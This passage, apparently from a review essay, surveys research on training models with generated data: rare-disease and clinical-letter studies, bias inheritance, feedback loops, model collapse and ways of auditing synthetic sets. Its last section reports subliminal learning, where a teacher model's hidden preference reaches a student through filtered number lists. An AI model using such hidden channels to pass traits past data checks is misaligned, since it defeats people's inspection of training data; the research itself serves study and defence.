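| Seidel and colleagues | Urgency, recommended place of care, sex, age, symptoms | Exact values within recorded ranges; wording (GPT-4.1) |

### Results on real test cases

None of these three projects trained a model and tested it on real patients. Songsiritat came closest, with improved recognition of medical terms, but the test used only 19 fictional notes written by the same doctor. The evidence that designed data can match or beat collected data comes from elsewhere.

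In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 49,170 real cases from published case reports, but these covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding 104,666 generated cases raised the coverage to 33%.

Their method starts from Orphanet, a reference database that sorts the symptoms of each rare disease into frequency categories such as "very frequent". For each case, the script chooses up to three of the common symptoms and includes each of the others with a probability that matches its category. To make the case messier, it then replaces some symptoms with vaguer terms, swaps in a few from similar-looking diseases, and sometimes drops part of the list, as a hurried doctor might.

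GPT-4o writes up the result without being given the name of the disease. This is a defence against the prototypes described earlier, because without the name the model can't fall back on the textbook patient. In a second pass, GPT-4o is given the name and corrects anything implausible, which could make some cases more like the textbook patient again.

Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of real and generated cases, then tested it on real case reports. The model was right 37.6% of the time when trained only on real cases and 39.1% when trained only on generated ones. Adding generated cases to the real ones helped most for diseases with no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy also kept rising slowly as the number of generated cases per disease increased from 1 to 30. The fitted curve implies that doubling the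 number improves accuracy by about 6% of its previous value.

The near-tie is harder to interpret than the gain on missing diseases. The generated collection is about twice as large as the real one. It also has the same number of cases for each disease, while the real training data is heavily concentrated on a few. The test takes at most three cases of each disease, so it resembles the generated data more closely. But Chen and colleagues report similar patterns on records from three hospitals, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how they built that test.

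Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, trained models to read letters from epilepsy clinics and work out how often the patient has seizures. They removed identifying details from ten real letters and had GPT-5 rewrite the letters around thousands of descriptions of seizure frequency. GPT-5 then read each new letter, and the researchers discarded it if the answer didn't match the intended label. This left about 15,000 letters, at a cost of roughly £300. They tested the models on 300 real letters from a London hospital, with labels that two senior clinicians had checked.

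Models trained on all the generated letters beat those trained on 1,481 real ones, but the two groups also learned to give different kinds of answer. The real letters had only a number as their label, such as 4 seizures a month. The generated ones also had a structured phrase ("4 to 5 per month"), an explanation and a supporting quotation. These are the results for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on the finer of two scoring scales:

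| Training letters | What the model learned to produce | Correct on real letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,481 real | Number | 74.3% |
| 1,797 generated | Number | 67.8% |
| 1,797 generated | Explanation, structured phrase, quotation | 75.0% |
| 15,000 generated | Explanation, structured phrase, quotation | 78.7% |

When the training answers were of the same kind, training on real letters gave scores more than six points higher than training on generated ones. All seven models in the study show this pattern, scoring 68% to 72% with generated letters and 74% to 80% with real ones when trained to give a number. Some of this gap may come from converting vague phrases into numbers, since the researchers counted "multiple" as 3. The richer answers added about seven points for MedGemma, but nobody tried them with real letters. If they helped as much there, training on 1,481 real letters would give higher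 scores than training on 15,000 generated ones.

The generated letters are still useful. Explanations and quotations are much easier to generate than to get from clinicians, and a hospital can't share its real letters at all. Training on generated letters also led to a smaller drop in performance when the case mix changed. More than half of the 300 test letters give no usable seizure frequency, and a model can score well by recognising them. On a subset of 150 letters with fewer of these, the MedGemma model trained on real letters fell from 74% to 55%, while the one trained on 15,000 generated letters fell from 79% to 70%. The case for designed data predicts this result, because the model trained on real letters had learned from one clinic's proportions.

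The generated letters weren't especially lifelike, either. In a blind test, two neurologists recognised every real letter, and one of them mistook only one generated letter in 30 for a doctor's. They noticed that the generated letters were thorough in an American, insurance-minded way and included examinations that British epilepsy clinics seldom do. For this task, having many ways of describing seizures seems to have mattered more than realism.

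Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026), in *RadAnnotate*, compared equal numbers of real and generated sentences from chest X-ray reports. Their models had to mark body parts and findings, and decide whether each finding was present, absent or uncertain. The score is F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

| Type of phrase | Real only | Generated only | Real plus 30% generated |
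|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Findings present | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Findings absent | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Uncertain findings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Generated sentences were nearly as good as real ones as training data, but every prompt had included two or three similar real sentences with expert labels. Adding generated sentences to the full real set made three of the four scores worse. Shetty and colleagues suspect that missing labels were the cause. A rough check suggested that between 23% and 53% of recognisable phrases in the generated sentences were unlabelled, depending on the type, which would teach a model to overlook such phrases.

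Generated data seems to help most when real data is scarce. Adding 50 generated examples of uncertain findings to 50 real ones raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.71, but adding more brought no further gain. The biggest improvement for rare diseases also came where there were no real cases.

Smolyak and colleagues' results are the most uneven. They simulated under-representation with training sets of 1,000 White patients and 100 from one minority group. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo data on 20 patients from the smaller group and asked it to generate more, without giving it outside statistics. In 13 of 17 comparisons, a model trained with the added synthetic patients ranked the smaller group's risks better than the original model and three standard remedies, including SMOTE. For Hispanic participants in the Framingham Heart Study, the AUC for coronary heart disease rose from 0.68 to 0.79. For Black participants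 in the same study, the AUC fell for all three outcomes, including from 0.68 to 0.62 for cardiovascular disease.

A second version of the prompt didn't name a group and drew its examples from the whole dataset. It did about as well, and was ahead in 7 of the 13 successful comparisons. So the benefit may have come largely from having more data rather than from representing the group better. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a newer one might do better.

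### Right shares, wrong combinations

Calibration usually matches one proportion at a time, so a dataset can match every proportion and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose again that 10% of new mothers' messages are urgent, compared with 4% of everyone else's. If new mothers send one message in six, the overall rate is 5%, and about 17 of every 1,000 real messages are urgent ones from new mothers. A script that assigns urgency and motherhood independently produces only about 8 such messages. The totals for urgent messages and for new mothers are still right, but a model trained on this data learns that new mothers' messages are no more likely to be urgent than anyone else's.

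Step 2 of the procedure avoids this by drawing the patient from the distribution of patients with that label. But public statistics mostly describe the population or the disease, and seldom break one down by the other. The problem grows quickly as more attributes are added, since ten attributes with four possible values each have over a million combinations.

Each of these projects has a version of the problem. In Warner and colleagues' tool, diagnoses don't depend on demographics, so a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old are equally likely to get any given diagnosis. Songsiritat's notes include only adults, but the target shares come from a survey of general practice as a whole, which presumably includes children. If so, matching the survey's figures for fever and earache gives adults too many of both. The Orphanet recipe draws most symptoms independently. If half of real patients have two particular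 symptoms and the other half have neither, only about a quarter of generated patients will have both.

Real examples in the prompt don't guarantee the right combinations of values either. In the Framingham data, blood pressure rises with age. Smolyak and colleagues found that this link was missing among the generated Hispanic participants, while the link between blood pressure and body mass index was too strong.

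Seidel and colleagues started from real cases but still produced prototypes, because they reduced each cluster to one typical patient. The vignette for a mostly female cluster will probably describe a woman, but its weight also counts the men in that cluster. Women made up 57.4% of the sample but 70.9% of the weighted vignettes. The share of children aged 9 to 13 fell from 2.2% to 0.2%, and the share of cases that could wait more than 24 hours fell from 14.0% to 7.7%. Combining typical answers can also produce a combination that few real patients have, and a preliminary review by medical experts found vignettes with contradictory timelines.

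The skew towards women made little difference to the triage software that Seidel and colleagues tested. Changing the recorded sex altered the recommendation for only three of the vignettes that had no sex-specific content. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other systems.

It is even harder to calibrate how patients within each group describe their symptoms. The clinic can use a census to find out how many of its patients are over 80, but not how an 80-year-old describes a heart attack in a message. The generator supplies that description, whatever patient attributes the script has drawn.

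### Where the statistics run out

People compile statistics from real cases, so a designer may lack the accurate statistics they need where cases are scarce. Chen and colleagues had to leave out nearly 2,000 rare diseases because nobody has recorded which symptoms go with them. Warner and colleagues had census tables for ethnicity but nothing reliable for diagnoses.

The reply is that summary knowledge often exists where usable records don't. Specialists can write down that a symptom is "very frequent" after seeing a few dozen patients over a career, and the database can publish that even when privacy law would prevent the release of the records. The gain of seven points on diseases without real training cases is good evidence for this. The model even improved on diseases it had no generated cases for, perhaps because training on some rare diseases helps with others. But a label such as "very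 frequent" covers a range of rates, and it describes the patients whom specialists have recognised. If doctors tend to miss mild cases, the database and anything generated from it will make the disease look more severe than it is in the population.

### Over-coverage and reweighting

Another reply is that designed data doesn't need realistic proportions. The designer can deliberately overrepresent rare cases, as in a case-control study, and restore the real proportions afterwards with weights or by correcting the model's scores.

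In the German set, for example, the 16 small emergency clusters supply 3.1% of the vignettes but contain only 0.5% of the assessments. Anyone testing a triage tool can examine all 16 individually, and weighting keeps them from counting for more than 0.5% of the average.

Chen and colleagues overrepresented rare diseases more heavily, with 30 sets of symptoms for each disease regardless of prevalence. In the generated cases, a disease that affects one person in a million is as common as one that affects one in 10,000, so a model that learned these proportions would overestimate the odds of the rarer disease relative to the other by a factor of 100. This may be harmless in a tool that gives doctors five suggestions to remind them of diseases they seldom see, but it would matter a great deal in screening ordinary patients. The tests on case reports and hospital records couldn't reveal this problem,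 because every patient in them had a rare disease.

Reweighting requires the true rates, which are often known only roughly for rare diseases. If a disease is known only to affect between 1 and 5 people in 10,000, the corrected odds are uncertain by a factor of five. Weights that correct one rate can also distort another. Seidel and colleagues could have given the male vignettes more weight until men made up 42.2% of the total, as in their sample, but this would also have increased the share of the complaints in those vignettes. They decided against it because the weights are supposed to show how common each pattern of symptoms is.

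## Whether trained models copy, weaken or amplify the distortion

Suppose the clinic labels 800 real messages, 5% of them urgent, and adds 200 generated ones, half of them urgent. The prevalence in the combined training data is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

A model trained on this file copies the distortion if it treats 14% of real messages as urgent. It weakens the distortion if that share is between 5% and 14%, and amplifies it if the share is above 14%.

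### What pulls a model away from copying

The more a message's wording reveals about urgency, the less a wrong prevalence matters. If the wording revealed nothing, the best guess for every message would be 14%, an exact copy of the file. If it always settled the question, the model would correctly find 5% urgent. The clinic's model, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, is in between. After training at 14% prevalence, it gives flagged messages a 59% chance of being urgent and the rest a 1.8% chance. It flags 140 of every 1,000 real messages, so its average prediction is:

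(140 × 59% + 860 × 1.8%) / 1,000 ≈ 9.8%

About half of the nine-point distortion is left.

The model may also learn to tell generated messages from real ones. If the generated messages are all in tidy sentences and few real ones are, the model can learn that tidy messages are urgent half the time and untidy ones 5% of the time. Most real messages would then get sensible scores, but a patient who writes tidily would get an inflated score. The model might also apply little of what it learned from the tidy messages to the untidy ones.

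Further training adjusts what a language model already associates with an emergency but doesn't erase it, so those earlier associations can counteract or reinforce a distortion in the new data.

Finally, a model that always gives the more likely label exaggerates majorities, as does a generator that always writes the most likely patient. The model will label every message in an ambiguous group urgent if 60% of such messages were urgent in the training data, and none if 14% were. Choosing labels at random with the right probabilities would preserve the proportions. This would make little sense in a triage tool, but it makes sense for a model that is producing data to train another model.

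### One round of training

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, write examples, then trained the same model on mixes of generated and real examples. The generated share was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The real examples were professional biographies from the web, with equal numbers of men and women in six professions, and answers to international opinion surveys. They then tested the trained models on ten tasks, including naming the profession in a biography, recommending a salary, choosing whom to hire, detecting hate speech and writing stories.

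Adding generated biographies made the model better at naming men's professions and worse at naming women's, whatever the share or type of generated data. Recommended salaries rose for both men and women, but rose more for men in most conditions. When the model chose among eight equally qualified candidates, it picked people with Spanish names more often and people with Arabic names less often.

The cultural tasks gave mixed results. On tasks directly about prejudice, such as detecting misogyny or insults, performance dropped even with a small share of generated data and kept dropping as the share grew. On more loosely related tasks, such as detecting spam or vulgar language, shares of 10% and 20% generally improved performance. The generated examples may have taught the model something useful about each culture despite their bias. The summary of the published version, *Understanding and Mitigating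 Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), mentions only the harms.

Most of this data was biased on purpose. Six of the seven biography prompts specified a gender, age, culture or name, and three of those described two people and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". The seventh asked only for a 100-word biography of someone in the profession, so it is the best guide to what a developer would get by default.

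With that plain prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture. The model trained on them still became worse at recognising women's professions, and its hiring choices were the most uneven of any condition. Counting the women in the training data would probably have led someone to predict the opposite.

Li and colleagues suggest that the text used in pretraining featured men more often than women. But the model trained without generated data had the same pretraining, so something in the generated text must also have contributed. One possibility is that the women in the generated text resembled each other more than real women do, although the experiment didn't test this. The only distortion that Li and colleagues counted in the plain condition was a surplus of women, so the result shows that generated data did harm but not that the model copied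 the distortion.

Two other details limit what these results show. The total number of training examples was fixed, so a model with 50% generated data had also lost half its real examples. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using 89,600 biographies and replacing half of them, the effect reversed. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose men less often. Li and colleagues suspect that fairness training had made GPT-4o-mini favour under-represented groups, and that its own output then reinforced this.

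Copying is easier to see when only the labels are generated. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) had versions of the language model Qwen2.5 label real texts. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on either these labels or human ones. The mix of texts was the same in both cases, so any difference came from the labels.

The table gives results for the larger labelling model, which has 7 billion parameters. Accuracy counts every text equally, while *macro-F1* averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

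| Texts | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model labels | Macro-F1, human labels | Macro-F1, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| Product descriptions | 96.3 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 | 71.5 | 79.4 | 60.6 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1 | 83.9 | 75.2 | 56.5 |

The classes were balanced or nearly balanced in the first two datasets but unequal in the other two, where macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on the rare classes.

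They also explain why more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. A classifier's expected error is roughly the gap between the true labels and the labelling model's labels, plus the gap between the labelling model's labels and what the classifier learns from them. More examples shrink the second gap but not the first. For example, if the labelling model overlooks half of all urgent messages of some kind, training on a million of its labels will make the classifier overlook those messages more consistently.

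Human labels did help when Lu and Smith used them for texts that Qwen labeled differently depending on the examples in its prompt. Macro-F1 rose to 78.0 for manifestos and 74.1 for tweets, close to the results with human labels throughout. Using human labels where Qwen's own probabilities showed the most uncertainty gave much lower scores (62.5 and 61.4), so Qwen's reported confidence was a poor guide to where its labels were wrong.

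Generated data doesn't always make an existing weakness worse, though. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) uses the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take a shortcut and answer yes if the second sentence uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor called the nurse" and "The nurse called the doctor".

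Zhang and Pavlick expected generated examples to favour the shortcut and so strengthen a model's reliance on it. They trained Llama-2-7B on real examples, had another copy of the model write 1.8 million new ones, and continued training the first copy on up to 73,080 of these. Performance didn't fall consistently on a test full of examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, although training on more real data usually gave better results on that test.

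Their counts suggest this is because the shortcut was barely more reliable in the generated data than in the real data. Pairs in which every word overlapped were about twice as common in the generated data, but the second sentence followed from the first in about 92% of them, compared with 90% in the real data. This slight distortion had no consistent effect on the model, but when the researchers selected generated examples in which the shortcut always worked, the model's accuracy on the relevant traps dropped towards zero in a single round.

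### Feedback over repeated rounds

A clinic creates a feedback loop when it uses its model to label new messages and trains the next model on the result. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved in *Data Feedback Loops* that under certain conditions the distortion stops growing, rather than increasing with each round until nothing else is left.

In Taori and Hashimoto's setup, each round adds some new cases labelled by people and some labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything so far. Let h be the share of new cases labelled by people. Let δ be the largest gap, across labels, between a label's share of a model's output and its share of the training data. They call δ the calibration error, though it concerns proportions in the output rather than individual probabilities.

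The limit has a simple explanation. Suppose the loop has settled down and the model's output is e percentage points too high. Only a share 1 − h of the training data comes from models, so that data is (1 − h) × e points too high. The model adds up to δ more, so at worst:

e = (1 − h) × e + δ, which gives e = δ / h

If a model adds one point of distortion per round and people label 20% of the new cases, the distortion can reach five points. The limit falls to two points if people label half of the new cases, and there is no limit if they label none.

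The proof assumes that the cases are always real and that δ doesn't grow as the data accumulates. If a language model also writes the messages, their contents can drift too, which the formula doesn't cover.

Sampling keeps δ small. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers that give no clue to whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that picks the likeliest label will label every photograph "nurse", and the next model will have even fewer examples of doctors. A model that samples its labels will label about two-thirds of the photographs "nurse", so the proportion passed on to the next model stays the same.

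The experiments mostly fit the theory. In an image-labelling task where half of the pictures showed dogs and models labelled 80% of the new images, the share labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. The classifier picked the most likely label instead of sampling one, but it still reproduced the training proportions well, probably because it fitted its training data so closely.

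Results were much worse for labelling people's gender in photographs. In activities where women made up 70% of the human labels, the first model labelled 90% of people as women. Because δ was already 20 points, a limit of five times δ is 100 points, which rules out nothing. The share labelled as women reached 97% after 16 rounds, and it still reached 95% when people labelled half of the new images. In activities where men predominated, the share labelled as men rose.

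Most of that increase, 20 of the 27 points, came from the first model, which had trained only on human labels, before there was any feedback. So a model can amplify a skew in its data in a single round, even when the data isn't AI-generated.

For text, Taori and Hashimoto compared sampling with *beam search*, which looks for the most likely continuation. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to complete sentences and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. After 13 rounds with 80% generated text, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, more than the theory's limit. Even sampling passes on any skew already in the generator's probabilities.

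### The loss of rare cases

In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, an extreme form of feedback that occurs when each model learns entirely from the previous one's output. Rare cases disappear first, and the output becomes increasingly uniform. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for a bell-shaped distribution, whose spread eventually shrinks to zero if every round replaces the old data with a fixed number of new samples.

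Rare cases can disappear from training data even when the generator is unbiased. Suppose that one urgent message in 200 comes from a patient who feels "off" after changing pills, and the generator produces such messages with exactly that probability. A batch of 200 urgent messages still has a 37% chance of containing none (0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times). If the next generator learns only from a batch with none, it has no such message to imitate, and neither does any generator after it. Common kinds of message are very unlikely to disappear this way.

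Most developers don't train this way, since they usually keep their real data. The original result therefore shows a risk of one procedure and is a poor guide to the effects of generated data in general. But it adds to the case against generators that favour typical patients, because a loop of this kind would lose unusual patients even if the first generator had represented them properly.

In *Fairness feedback loops: Training on synthetic data amplifies bias* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot argue that such loops also increase unfairness between groups. Qiao and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that the loops reduce diversity.

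### Does bias grow before general ability falls?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias increases before the usual signs of collapse appear, so developers could miss it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions. They then repeatedly had it write new biographies and trained it on those, discarding the previous batch each time.

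The model generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of each text on average. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one.

To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession, they subtracted the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men. The *opportunity gap* is the square root of the average squared difference, so differences favoring men and differences favoring women don't cancel out. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

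They also ran a control in which the model kept training on the original human biographies. Each cell below gives the opportunity gap, followed by the MMLU score:

| Further rounds | Human text | Seeded generation | Few-shot generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 |
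| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 |
| 5 | not run | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 |

The first round supports the argument, since the gap widened by about three points with both methods while general knowledge barely changed. The control strengthens it, because the gap didn't widen with human text. But the largest gaps under seeded generation came after MMLU had fallen by more than eight points. A developer tracking general knowledge would have noticed a problem by then.

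The control also shows that generated text wasn't the main cause of the lost knowledge under seeded generation. After four further rounds, the model had lost 7.6 points with human text and 8.3 with seeded text. Repeatedly training a tiny model on biographies seems to make it lose other knowledge, whether the biographies are human-written or generated. Few-shot text caused considerably more loss than either human or seeded text.

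With few-shot generation, the gap returned almost to its original size, but this was hardly a recovery, because by then the model was scoring at about chance on MMLU and its accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A gap can close because a model has become equally bad for everyone, as it would for attorneys if the model labeled every attorney a paralegal.

Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the net rise in the sum of squared gaps under seeded generation. The gap for attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points, as the model increasingly misclassified female attorneys as paralegals. The gap for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in the other direction, as it misclassified male nurses as physicians. Both changes follow familiar stereotypes and resemble Taori and Hashimoto's hypothetical example of nurses and doctors. Each text began with the opening of a real biography,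 so the balance of men and women should have stayed much the same. The problem was probably in the generated continuations.

The gaps for other professions changed erratically. For physicians, the gap went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12 in successive rounds. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of a three-point change in the overall gap is due to chance.

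Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving as bias grew, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. A measure of how differently the model predicts men's and women's biographies also grew, but it grew almost as much in the control. Scores on a test of stereotyped associations doubled under seeded generation, but the researchers report none for the control.

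A second version of the experiment gives better support. A fresh copy of the starting model learned from each new batch, so the effects of repeated training didn't build up. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 with seeded generation and 18.9 with few-shot generation, and MMLU had fallen by only three to five points. But with seeded generation the gap was already 17.5 after the first round, which suggests that the bias rose once, with little sign of further growth in later rounds.

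### How much real data is enough?

The usual remedy for collapse is to mix real data back into the training set, but none of those rounds added complete real biographies. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested both replacing old data and keeping the original real data along with every generated batch. When all the data was kept, the error no longer grew without limit. The researchers generated their data by sampling, and left the effect of always choosing the most likely output for later work.

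According to the theory that Qiao and colleagues summarise, accumulation makes the expected variance of bell-shaped data with 100 samples per round settle at about 98% of its original value instead of shrinking to zero.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues seem to contradict this. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites them as showing that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data.

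Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses it for an error that grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues use it for an error that stops shrinking. The same model can therefore collapse in the second sense but not the first. If a fixed share of the data is systematically wrong, adding more of the same mixture won't remove the error, for the reason Lu and Smith give for labels. A small remaining error may be tolerable in a clinic's triage tool, but it would be a serious problem for a company spending billions to make a model slightly better.

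Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, found that one half is an important threshold in a simple version of the problem. The task is to estimate an average when a share α of each round's data is centred on the previous estimate instead of the truth. If α is at most one half, the variance of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, as it would with purely real data. Above one half, it shrinks roughly in proportion to:

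1 / t^(2(1 − α))

With 80% synthetic data, the exponent is 0.4, so cutting the variance to a tenth takes about 316 times as many rounds, compared with 10 times as many when half the data or less is synthetic. Amin and colleagues also proved that a classifier trained in the ordinary way can stop improving once more than half of each round's labels come from its predecessor. Other algorithms can still learn the correct rule, but the proof does not account for how much computing they would need.

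Keeping half of the data real doesn't guarantee fairness, though. Li and colleagues repeated their training over several rounds, each time using half real data and half data generated from the plain prompt. The gap between men's and women's recommended salaries still widened from round to round, and accuracy at naming professions eventually fell for both groups. Amin and colleagues' average is a milder case, because its synthetic data repeats earlier random errors without adding a consistent bias.

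Filtering can also undo the benefit of keeping real data. Qiao and colleagues studied organisations, such as hospitals, that can compare generated data only with their own records. A hospital that keeps the generated cases most like its own patients discards the kinds of patient it seldom sees. Qiao and colleagues proved that this kind of selection shrinks variety in the data towards zero, even if the hospital never discards its original records. Each step looks like quality control, and the surviving examples may well be realistic.

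Developers with plenty of real data may have little reason to add generated data. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes to answer questions and complete stories, using generated data with seven levels of variety. More variety usually helped, but at every level the models did worse than those trained on the same amount of real data. Mixing in moderately varied generated examples improved results when labelled data was scarce, while highly varied examples could worsen results, apparently because they differed more from the real data.

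The overall share of generated data can be misleading for rare classes. Generated messages make up only 20% of the clinic's mixed file but 71% of its urgent examples, because the 800 real messages include 40 urgent ones and the 200 generated messages include 100. To keep generated messages to half of the urgent class, the clinic could add only 40 urgent ones.

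## Whether inspecting the data shows what a model will inherit

The clinic can count the generated messages in its urgent class, but it can't tell from the count what a model will learn from them. In the biography experiment, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men, yet the model trained on its output still got worse at recognising women's professions. Someone inspecting a generated file can read single examples, count attributes over the whole set, or compare the set with real data. Each method finds different faults, but some tendencies pass from one model to another through the data even when the usual checks find nothing.

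### Reading and counting

People reading the data can find faults within a single example, such as a wrong label or a symptom that contradicts the diagnosis, but they have to count across the whole set to find a skew, such as 186 of 250 generated patients being named John.

*ESL-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated health histories, uses separate checks for individual rules and for how often events occur. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the rules for how events such as illnesses change a patient's measurements, checking the direction, rough size and timing of each effect. An audit compares the frequency of events, which no clinician could judge from a single rule, with published figures.

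Checking a dataset by counting requires reference figures and a threshold for acceptable differences. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of invented people for testing AI assistants, compares age by sex, education and marital status with public statistics in five countries. The check finds the category with the largest gap for each attribute, then averages those gaps for each country. The target was an average of at most 7 percentage points, and all five countries missed it, with averages of 7.4 to 8.9. India had the largest average gap because its age groups were off by about 12 points for both men and women. Few datasets come with a check this explicit, but it covers only attributes that someone thought to count and for which official statistics already existed.

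Counting each attribute separately also misses how attributes go together. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that when language models answer surveys in place of people, their answers cover too narrow a range and agree with one another too well. Separate counts would reveal only the narrow range.

### Comparing the set with real data

A statistical test can compare combinations of attributes directly. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) applied one to synthetic crash records. A generator built from decision trees failed the overall test and separate tests for weather, light, rural or urban location and worst injury, because it produced the most common categories too often. A second generator, a Gaussian copula, passed all four separate tests. Its p-value on the overall test was 0.105, meaning that a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time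 in ten if the data matched. The paper treats this as a hint of a problem that the separate tests missed. The hint is weak, but passing such a test is also only weak evidence that the data match, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. A classifier that can't tell them apart will have an AUC of about 0.5. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), classifiers separated real from generated photographs with an AUC of 0.915 to 0.975, even though the generated ones looked good. The paper also points out that emails generated one at a time may each look right while the set lacks the repeated people and near-duplicates of a real archive. A clinic's real inbox, for example, might have three messages from one patient about the same rash.

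A high AUC shows that the sets differ, but not whether the difference matters. Two neurologists recognised every real epilepsy letter in a blind test, but models trained on the generated letters were still useful.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, get closer to what matters by measuring how easily a model learns each example. They train a small text classifier and repeatedly record the probability it gives to the example's own label. The average is the example's *confidence*, the standard deviation is its *variability*, and the share of checks at which the classifier's first choice matches the label is its *correctness*. With four checks, three of the clinic's messages might look like this:

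| Message and label | Probability of the label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing chest pain, urgent | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 100% |
| "Off" since changing pills, urgent | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Moving an appointment, urgent by mistake | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0% |

Lago and colleagues call such examples easy, ambiguous and hard. They had six open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, write film reviews, tweets labelled with emotions, and sentences with grammatical annotations. Most of the generated reviews and tweets were easier to learn than human ones, as one would expect if a model asked for an example of a label writes a clear-cut one. On real film reviews with five possible ratings, a classifier trained on human examples was right 58% of the time, compared with 38% to 43% for classifiers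 trained on generated ones. Generated sentences annotated with full grammatical trees were harder to learn than the human versions, probably because the models annotated them badly.

The researchers also tried four prompts, from a bare request to one that showed the model ambiguous human examples and asked for more like them. The choice of prompt had no consistent effect on how easy the output was to learn. This is some evidence that asking a model for borderline cases doesn't reliably produce them, though larger models may follow such a request better.

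These measures describe how hard the labels are to learn, so a file in which every patient is a woman could have much the same profile as a balanced one. The difficulty of generated examples also varied more systematically between classifiers than the difficulty of human examples did, so a profile measured with one model may not hold for the model the clinic trains. Any comparison also requires data known to be real. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if people publish generated survey answers as human ones, the reference data will come to contain the same faults.

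### A preference carried by numbers

So far the faults have been in what the examples contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They call the generator a teacher and the downstream model a student. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the main experiment:

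1. The researchers tell GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards every answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, trains on these lists without ever seeing the instruction about owls.
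5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

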